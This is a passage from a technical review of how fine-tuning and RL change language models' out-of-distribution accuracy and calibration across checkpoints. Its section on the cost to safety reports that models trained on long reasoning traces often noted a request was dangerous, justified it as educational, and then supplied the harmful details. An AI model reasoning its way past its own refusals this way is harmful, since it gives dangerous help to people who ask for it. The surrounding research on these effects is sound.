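That calculation assumes independent errors, as if each checkpoint had its own set of questions. Checkpoints usually answer the same questions, and a set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess of the best score is

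$$1.87 \times 3.55 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \text{ points}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the excess is about 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

Testing checkpoints on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which two checkpoints differ contribute to the change in accuracy. Suppose the best checkpoint gets 112 questions right and the last gets 99, having lost 20 and gained 7. The drop is 6.6 percentage points, about 2.5 times its standard error of 2.6. This would be significant if the two checkpoints had been chosen in advance. But if researchers picked the best of 19 earlier checkpoints to compare with the last, a simple correction for 19 comparisons requires a drop of about 3.0 standard errors, so this one is not significant.

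Testing both checkpoints on new questions can show whether the chosen one is really better than the last one. Finding out whether other runs would peak at the same point requires training with new seeds, because random movements of the weights may have made this particular checkpoint better.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

A convincing demonstration that performance reverses during training needs several things:

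- Researchers name the metric and the kind of shift in advance, and report accuracy alongside a continuous measure such as NLL. In grokking, for example, only the loss reverses.
- They save checkpoints often enough to distinguish one broad peak from repeated oscillation.
- They locate the peak on one set of questions or seeds and measure its height on another.
- They repeat the run with several seeds and give an interval for the change between fixed training steps, not just for each score.
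- They check that the reversal survives a different learning-rate schedule, or compare models that have each completed their schedule.
- They vary the proposed cause. The peak in double descent disappears when the label noise does, which is better evidence for the role of noise than any single curve.
- They train for long enough to see the reversal, and state how long that was. In-context learning looked permanent at 500,000 steps.

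## Fine-tuned language models: early peaks and late recoveries

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or both. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable. Researchers have found two opposite curves for out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy during SFT. On a card game with a changed rule, accuracy peaked early and then declined. When models learned from long mathematics solutions, accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply at first and later rose well above its starting level.

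### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

In 2025, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. One was the card game described earlier, in which face cards have different values in training and in the OOD test. The other was navigating city streets, where the model had to use compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. The researchers began with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

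| OOD test with a changed rule | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, scenes as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, scenes as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card game scores count solved hands, and the navigation scores count correct single steps. RL also helped when only the appearance of the cards changed. Training on black suits with RL raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

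This comparison shows which method works better from one checkpoint. It doesn't show that RL beats the best model SFT can produce, because both methods started after some SFT, and OOD accuracy may have been higher at an earlier checkpoint.

The effect of RL depended on the checkpoint it started from. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model on the text version of the card game, every run failed because the model's rambling answers contained nothing that could be scored. RL also failed to restore OOD accuracy from a checkpoint with too much SFT, where the model kept applying the training rule. The gain from RL also depended on feedback from a checker, which assessed each formula so that the model could try again. RL raised OOD accuracy on the card game by 6.0 points with up to ten tries, but by only 0.5 points with a single try.

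### An early peak on the card game

Jin and colleagues repeated the card game with the same Llama model and with Qwen-2.5-7B, testing each of many checkpoints on 234 hands. Llama's OOD accuracy rose from zero at checkpoint 10 to 17.5% at checkpoint 140, then declined until SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100. ID test loss did not reveal this decline, which they call OOD forgetting.

Much of the early rise in accuracy came from the model learning to write answers in a legal format. At checkpoint 10, 80% of its attempts had an illegal format, but at checkpoint 30 only 1% did, and accuracy had reached 10.3%. The position of the peak is uncertain because accuracy varied between 13.3% and 17.5% from checkpoint 60 to checkpoint 150, and the standard error of one score is about 2.5 points. The 17.5% is also likely to be an overestimate because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

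The size of the decline varied between runs. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports accuracy at the peak, after full SFT and after RL. Assuming the same 234 hands were used, Llama solved 41 at the peak, 21 after full SFT and 36 after RL, while Qwen solved 46, 40 and 46. Qwen's six-hand drop is well within sampling error, so it is weak evidence of forgetting. For Llama, RL reversed 15 hands of the 20-hand drop, or 75%, although the paper puts the recovery at 85%.

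Another SFT run in the later paper provides better evidence. Between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7% (38 hands to 11), while ID accuracy rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. This comparison uses the first and last checkpoints listed, so it doesn't depend on picking the best checkpoint.

The peak was not always early. On Jin and colleagues' other two tasks, navigation and matrix calculations, the best OOD checkpoint ranged from 45 to 650. In one run, the best checkpoint was 95 and RL began at 100, so OOD performance had almost no time to decline before RL.

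On the card game with the changed rule, OOD loss rose from checkpoint 50 to 140 even though OOD accuracy improved. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model increasingly gave face cards their old values, which raised the loss, but became better at arithmetic when it used the new ones. Their error counts don't clearly support this, since the share of attempts that used wrong numbers fell from 4.3% at checkpoint 50 to 3.8% at checkpoint 140.

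Another possible reason is that a hand can have several solutions, while the loss compares the model's answer with only one. For the cards 1, 3, 10 and 6, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) equal 24. If the reference answer is the one with division and the model assigns more probability to the one with multiplication, its loss rises even though its answer is correct.

### When RL can restore the lost accuracy

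To find out when RL helps, Jin and colleagues started RL from SFT checkpoints between 0 and 1,600. For Llama, RL restored OOD accuracy only when started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, with some loss of ID accuracy, and it generally did not exceed the best score from SFT alone.

They attribute these limits to the balance of rewards. RL raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. If nearly all answers fail, or nearly all succeed, the model learns little from this comparison. Llama's ID accuracy was roughly 40% to 80% at the checkpoints where RL worked.

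They repeated the test on Qwen with a different RL algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. RL raised OOD accuracy when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. The table shows six of the 16 starting checkpoints.

| SFT checkpoint | ID accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy after RL |
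|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

Each test used only 234 hands, so most of these changes are too small to establish individually. The pattern of consecutive gains, with losses before and after them, is more convincing, but all the results depend on one SFT run and one set of hands. RL did not raise the highest score, which was 19.7% both before and after it.

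For Qwen, however, RL helped at 32% ID accuracy and hurt at 61% to 68%, which is within the range where it had helped Llama. A developer therefore can't use that range to decide when to start RL on a new model. Jin and colleagues also measured the shape of the reward signal more directly, but they derived their thresholds from the same checkpoints they were trying to explain.

### A wider test with Qwen

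The card game is artificial, so Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on reasoning data from Open-R1, an open reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with RL on mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Best OOD checkpoint | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
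| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (many graduate subjects) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

The best OOD checkpoint here appears to be the model before fine-tuning, since its scores match those the paper lists elsewhere for the base model. OOD performance therefore fell without first rising above its starting level. This supports the claim that SFT can damage other abilities and that RL can repair some of the damage, but it doesn't reproduce the early peak seen on the card game.

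The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. After RL, the model more than recovered its lost performance on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, scoring more than four points above its starting level. RL barely improved its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and that score remained nine points below its starting level.

With Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model, RL again helped only from some checkpoints. On four OOD benchmarks, RL raised every score when it started from SFT checkpoint 600 or 1,400. When it started from checkpoint 2,400, RL lowered three scores and left the fourth unchanged.

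RL alone can also cause damage. After 400 steps of RL without SFT, Qwen-2.5-7B's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its GPQA score fell from 33.9 to 15.2. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. The scoring program probably could not read the format of some answers.

### Did rotating singular vectors cause the forgetting?

Jin and colleagues looked for the change inside the network that accompanies forgetting. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into three parts:

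$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how strongly the matrix maps each input direction to its corresponding output direction. Training can change these strengths, rotate the directions, or do both.

One experiment compared the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy to the one at the end of SFT. Restoring the earlier singular values in the final model had almost no effect, but restoring the earlier singular directions changed performance much more. In Llama, restoring some of the directions recovered OOD accuracy, while restoring many lowered ID accuracy. Qwen's OOD accuracy changed much less than Llama's.

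This contrast is weaker evidence about cause than it seems. Write "best" for the earlier checkpoint and "end" for the final one. If all the earlier directions go back but the final strengths remain, the result differs from the earlier matrix by

$$U_{\text{best}} \Sigma_{\text{end}} V_{\text{best}}^\top - W_{\text{best}} = U_{\text{best}} \left(\Sigma_{\text{end}} - \Sigma_{\text{best}}\right) V_{\text{best}}^\top$$

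The singular values changed by no more than about 0.005 in the plotted matrices, so restoring all the directions nearly restores the old weights, and restoring the singular values changes almost nothing. Only the first would therefore undo forgetting, whatever aspect of the weight change caused it.

Restoring only some directions helps show which changes matter. Llama's OOD accuracy recovered when the researchers restored the first ten and last five layers. The earlier paper, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found that restoring the first quarter of the layers, or the directions with the largest 20% of singular values, recovered 70% to 80% of OOD performance. But the amount of rotation alone can't explain the results. In the matrix that Jin and colleagues plotted, the directions were about as far from the original model's after RL as before it, even though RL had restored OOD accuracy.

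They also intervened during training by removing the part of each update that would rotate the strongest directions. If $G$ is the gradient and $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ directions to protect, the modified gradient is

$$\tilde{G} = \left(I - U_k U_k^\top\right) G \left(I - V_k V_k^\top\right)$$

From checkpoint 800 to 1,200, protected training had an average OOD accuracy of 8.5%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary SFT, and similar ID accuracy. But its OOD accuracy had started at 15.4%, so protection slowed the decline without stopping it. The projection makes updates smaller as well as changing their direction. A control that removed equally large parts of the updates in random directions would show whether protecting these particular directions matters. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary and say their experiments do not give a complete causal account.

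### A dip and recovery after long reasoning traces

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that stopping SFT early can make it look worse than it is. They fine-tuned several base models, which had no previous instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct final answers. Each solution included a long reasoning trace with false starts, checks and corrections.

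The main run used Qwen3-14B and lasted eight epochs of 80 steps each. The table shows averages over three random seeds. MATH500 is the in-distribution mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Step | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
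| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Scores at step 20 varied by at most about one point between seeds on the three OOD tests shown, so the drops of 12 to 29 points are not noise. Someone who evaluated the model only at step 20 would conclude that SFT had badly damaged it. After a full epoch, the model was better at programming and science but still worse at following instructions.

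Some of the dip may come from answers cut off at the 32,768-token limit, since an answer without a conclusion counts as wrong. The average GPQA answer at step 20 was 23,300 tokens long. If finished answers averaged 5,000 tokens, about two thirds of all answers must have hit the limit. Scoring only the finished answers would show how much of the drop remained.

Length can't be the whole explanation, however. On LiveCodeBench, the average answer grew from 14,700 to 21,400 tokens between steps 20 and 40, while accuracy more than doubled. Ren and colleagues suggest that models first copy the look of long reasoning and only later learn to use it. Counts of phrases such as "let me check" partly fit this, but a model can write such a phrase without checking anything.

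Checkpoint spacing also affects whether the dip is visible. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 10% of each run. In a 16-epoch run with the same maximum rate, this warm-up lasted 128 steps instead of 64, and the saved checkpoints showed hardly any dip in programming or science. Under a linear warm-up, the sum of the learning rates grows with the square of the number of steps. The longer run therefore needed $20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28, steps to reach the sum that the main run had at step 20. It saved checkpoints at steps 20 and 40, so they could easily have missed a short dip.

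### Repetition, and training for too long

A longer run has more training steps and repeats each example more often. Ren and colleagues compared three schedules with 640 steps each.

| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
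| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The last two schedules each process 20,480 examples in total, but training eight times on a small set worked much better than training once on a large one. More steps alone therefore don't explain the benefit of longer training. The first schedule did best but processed eight times as many examples, so its lead over the second could reflect larger batches as well as more varied data.

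With 16 epochs and a learning rate that fell gradually from $5 \times 10^{-5}$, out-of-distribution scores mostly held steady or kept improving. Holding the rate constant at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ lowered some scores late in training. For example, IFEval fell from 66.8% at step 640 to 60.9% at step 1,280.

With the constant learning rate doubled to $10^{-4}$, accuracy dipped, recovered and then declined broadly. LiveCodeBench accuracy fell to 16.7% at step 20, rose to 51.3% at step 320 and dropped to 30.9% by step 1,280, below the base model's score. Accuracy fell even on AIME 2024, whose mathematics problems resemble the training data, from 56.7% at step 320 to 37.0% at step 1,280. Over the same steps, answers generally became longer again.

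Part of this late decline may be reversible. Under the high constant rate, GPQA accuracy was 54.5% at step 800, 42.3% at step 960 and 57.2% at step 1,120. Such large swings suggest the model was moving between better and worse states rather than steadily losing knowledge.

### Data quality and model strength

The recovery depended on what the model learned from. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on four sets of answers. The main set contained model-written solutions to mathematics problems, with reasoning traces. The second kept these solutions but removed the traces, and the third used short human-written solutions to the same problems, of uneven quality. The fourth used long traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

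| Training answers | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Long traces, mathematics | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions without traces | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long traces, Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions left the model worse on all four tests, and longer training brought little recovery. A study that used only these solutions would find that SFT fails to generalize. Training on long traces from the game Countdown improved performance in science and programming, even though the game teaches neither. This suggests that the model learned general habits such as trying alternatives and checking results. The benefit didn't extend to instruction following, and a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B,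 gained little in mathematics from the same game.

Model strength also mattered. With the main dataset, GPQA accuracy rose from 41.8% to 63.3% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 37.5% to 48.5% for the 8-billion one, but fell from 14.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion one. The 4-billion model rose from 14.6% to 37.9%, but it started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish its answers and format them correctly. The smallest model did improve on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

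Ren and colleagues also found the dip and recovery with solutions from a different teacher, with programming data instead of mathematics, and on most tests of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. On IFEval, however, Granite's score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%.

In their results, RL also did not always generalize better than SFT. With the same problems, base model and number of updates, SFT scored 63.3% on GPQA, while two versions of RL scored 51.2% and 49.3%. However, SFT had an advantage because its model was trained on a stronger model's solutions, while the RL models had to generate their own. The total computation also differed.

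### The cost to safety

Better reasoning came with weaker refusals. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The share of requests that Qwen3-14B fully carried out rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after training on long mathematics traces, and to 23.3% after training on the same solutions without the traces.

Since the problems and final solutions were the same, the traces must account for most of the increase. The researchers think the model learned to keep working around obstacles, including its own reasons to refuse. They found responses in which it wrote that a request was dangerous, then that the purpose was educational, and then gave the harmful details. A phrase-matching program found this pattern in 6.3% of the base model's answers and 67.3% of the trained model's. The pattern became more common across checkpoints as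 harmful answers did, but that correlation doesn't show that the educational justifications caused the harmful answers.

### Why the two curves differ

The card game and mathematics experiments differ in at least six ways, so the opposite curves can't be attributed to any one of them.

| Factor | Card game | Mathematics solutions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training answers | Short formulas | Long reasoning traces | Varied for mathematics only |
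| OOD test | Changed rule | New subjects | Not varied alone |
| Base model | Llama 11B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B and others | Strength varied for mathematics |
| Run length | 800 to 1,600 checkpoints | 80 to 1,280 steps | Followed in both |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | Usually $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Varied from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ for mathematics |
| Model's own answers | Short, fixed format | Up to 32,768 tokens | Measured, not varied |

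Short training answers don't necessarily lead to forgetting. When Ren and colleagues removed the traces, Qwen3-14B ended above its starting level on all four tests in the table and showed no large dip at the steps they list, though they don't list step 20, where the dip was deepest with long traces. The model's own answers being long enough to run out of tokens may explain part of the dip with long traces, but a model that writes short formulas is unlikely to run out.

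The changed rule plausibly explains the decline on the card game. Every training example with a face card reinforces the value 10, which is wrong in the test, whereas training on mathematics solutions creates no such conflict with a test on program code. The explanation also fits the model that kept applying the training rule after too much SFT. But Jin and colleagues also compared the best and final SFT checkpoints of their two models on five ordinary benchmarks, and eight of the ten scores were lower at the final checkpoint. A conflict between rules is unlikely to explain those losses.

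The choice of base model also doesn't fully explain the difference. When Ren and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B on their mathematics data, its GPQA accuracy fell from 26.9% to 9.6% and then rose to 35.9%. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family and size on Open-R1 and found a drop that only RL reversed.

The learning rate could reconcile these two results. In a run by Ren and colleagues with a rate of $10^{-5}$, Qwen3-14B's IFEval score was still only 41.6% after two epochs, down from 64.2% at the start. Jin and colleagues list a rate ten times lower. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough guide to how far a model has moved. If each of Jin and colleagues' checkpoints is one step, even 2,400 steps at their rate add up to at most 0.0024. The main mathematics run reached this total after its first epoch, when IFEval was still six points below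 its starting level.

On this view, the Open-R1 runs may have stopped before a recovery could begin. This is conjecture, because the batch sizes, data and models also differ, and the 3-billion-parameter model's IFEval scores were still falling at checkpoint 2,400. The explanation is also less convincing for the card game, where ID accuracy had already risen substantially and further training would keep reinforcing the old rule.

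Countdown is almost the same game as the one with cards, so researchers could use it to separate these factors. They could train one model on card hands with short answers and another on the same hands with long traces, each at a low and a high learning rate. Testing every checkpoint on both the changed rule and science questions would show whether the shape of the curve depends on the length of the training answers, the learning rate or the kind of shift.

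## Confidence of language models from pretraining to post-training

Language models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, but later fine-tuning tends to make their calibration worse. How much calibration changes, and sometimes whether it worsens or improves, depends on how researchers measure confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

A language model's confidence can mean at least three things, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that they are not interchangeable. One is the probability of the text itself. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, it is

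$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer depends on how the answer is worded. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.20 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.10. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40, but the model names Paris 70% of the time. To measure confidence across wordings, researchers sample many answers, group those with the same meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They can also ask the model to state a probability in words, which is usually the only kind of confidence that users see.

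A model's answer probabilities can be well calibrated even when its stated confidence is not. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (before instruction tuning) answered 85.2% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Its probabilities for the listed options had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.016. When prompted to state its confidence, it gave an average of 27.4%, with an ECE of 0.591.

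### Calibration during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked token probabilities through the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, testing checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals. On ordinary text, ECE fell very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it finishes learning.

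On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy barely rose above chance, but calibration improved until the last checkpoint. The improvement must have come mainly from the model becoming less sure of its guesses. Expected calibration error (ECE) then rose at step 143,000, the end of the run. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason, but a rise at one checkpoint in one run is weak evidence for it.

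### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why how often its complete answers agree should match how often they are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that poor calibration would leave an easy way to lower the loss, and that pretraining would probably make that improvement.

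Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making all wordings of that answer less probable:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ has the most common meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting $\tau = -0.44$ lowers agreement from 0.70 to 0.60 and the average loss by 0.023 nats per question. More generally, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's agreement is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction of this kind, with $\tau$ chosen separately for each level of confidence, would lower its loss on them.

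The argument also needs two premises that they support but do not fully prove. The first is that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the model to learn. The second is that this particular correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting its answer at the first token. If $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up with the most common meaning once a given token is written, that token's new probability is

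$$\tilde p(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\bigl(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}\bigr)$$

The model therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris" before it generates any text, but it doesn't need to estimate whether that answer is correct.

Image classifiers often violate the first premise, because their developers care about test error and may keep training after test loss has started to rise. Temperature scaling is then a simple correction that training has not made. Language model developers watch validation loss and stop before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why base models are more consistently calibrated than classifiers.

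They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, hard factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, either in a few words or in a full sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

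The main exceptions were ones that the theory allows for:

- **Step-by-step reasoning.** A model usually can't tell what answer it will reach before it has worked through a hard problem. On mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest scatter, agreement is only 0.60, but the most common answer is correct.
- **Training with other objectives.** The proof needs a loss such as cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version fine-tuned to imitate answers stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, did not.

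The theory also predicts little about calibration on questions unlike the pretraining data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA because its questions target common misconceptions.

They also tested the second premise directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

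All these tests used finished models, so they support the link between calibration and predictable answers better than the claim about when training stops. Testing that claim would require training a language model after its validation loss begins to rise and measuring its agreement at each checkpoint. Xie and colleagues came close to this test when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and found that validation ECE fell and then rose.

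Good calibration also doesn't prevent a base model from stating falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a lower bound on a base model's error rate. The bound includes a miscalibration term $\delta$, which they argue is small after pretraining. When $\delta$ is small, the model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

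### Does confidence follow changes in knowledge?

A model can be well calibrated by recognizing which questions are generally hard, even if it can't tell whether it has learned a particular fact. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities using pretraining checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models and Marin 8B. For each pair of later checkpoints, it selects the questions that one answered correctly and the other incorrectly. Both checkpoints answer the same question, so its difficulty can't show which one is right.

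They compared two measures of confidence, agreement among answers and the predictions of small add-ons trained to judge whether an answer is correct. They trained some add-ons only on earlier checkpoints and others on the later checkpoints used for testing. The table gives the AUROC (AUC) for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by their confidence, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

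| Source of confidence | Marin 8B, all questions | Marin 8B, changed questions | Olmo 3 32B, all questions | Olmo 3 32B, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, higher for later checkpoints | 0.549 | 0.735 | 0.549 | 0.653 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.893 | 0.754 |
| Add-on trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.860 | 0.757 |
| Add-on trained on later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.894 | 0.840 |

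Over all questions, agreement does almost as well as the add-on trained on the later checkpoints, but it does much worse than the add-on for questions whose answers change during training. Part of agreement's drop on these questions is probably unavoidable, because the model has often only partly learned the answers. The add-on also does worse on them, but for Marin its AUC falls by 0.065, compared with 0.126 for agreement.

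A score of 0.760 means little by itself, because later checkpoints are usually the ones that are right, and a rule that uses only a checkpoint's age scores 0.735 (first row). Wang and colleagues also report a measure that gives equal weight to questions the model learned and questions it lost. By that measure, Marin's agreement was higher for the correct answer in about 67% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 73% for the add-on trained on later checkpoints and 50% for the age rule. Agreement responds to what the model has learned, but not reliably enough to show whether it has learned a given fact.

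Another control shows why results over all questions can mislead. Wang and colleagues reused an earlier checkpoint's agreement scores on TriviaQA, unchanged, for later checkpoints. These scores contained no information about the later checkpoints, yet their AUC was 0.83 to 0.85 over all questions. On the changed questions, their AUC was exactly 0.50.

Add-ons that perform similarly on one checkpoint can also perform very differently on another. On the finished Olmo 3 7B, an add-on trained on the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining had an AUC of 0.870, close to the 0.885 of one trained on the finished model. On the 10% checkpoint, the early add-on scored 0.860 and the late one 0.671. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while an add-on trained late may rely on features that did not exist earlier. Training one add-on on several checkpoints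 at once helped, presumably because it had to use features the checkpoints share.

### What instruction tuning changes

Proskurina and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, tuning raised the models' stated confidence and worsened the ECE of their option probabilities. The ECE of stated confidence improved in six comparisons and worsened in three. The table shows one benchmark for each model, with the base version's result first.

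| | Accuracy | ECE of option probabilities | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 0.016 → 0.127 | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |

During tuning, Llama's stated confidence went from far below its accuracy to somewhat above it, so its calibration improved even though it became overconfident. Someone who measured only stated confidence would conclude that tuning helped calibration.

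Studies disagree about which stage of post-training worsens calibration. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in 2023 and found that imitating instruction data worsened calibration, while the reinforcement learning that followed left it roughly unchanged. In the Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, imitation worsened calibration only a little, and preference training worsened it much more. The studies measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among answers. Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on ordinary text, facts and exam questions, which were unlike the instruction data, and cross-entropy training gives no reason to expect good calibration on data unlike the training set.

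Few studies test several points during instruction tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares models before fine-tuning, after one epoch and at the end. Its measure of how well a confidence score picks out the answers to reject runs from about zero for a useless score to one for a perfect score. With average token probability as the confidence score, this measure rose from 0.064 to 0.364 in the first epoch on the reading test SQuAD and ended at 0.345, but it stayed near zero on GSM8K mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the paper also reports drops of up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next.

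Much of the damage to option probabilities is reversible. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a tuned model's temperature so that its confidence was close to the base model's. They used only questions on which both models gave the same answer, because the base model's confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to the accuracy of a different answer from the tuned model. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of the tuned Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086 without labelled data. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs labelled data, lowered it to 0.098.

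These results come mostly from open models of modest size. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Confidence during reinforcement learning

RL on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't reward a model for staying uncertain. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. Sampling answers with those probabilities would get an average reward of only 0.52, while always answering A would get 0.60. RL therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

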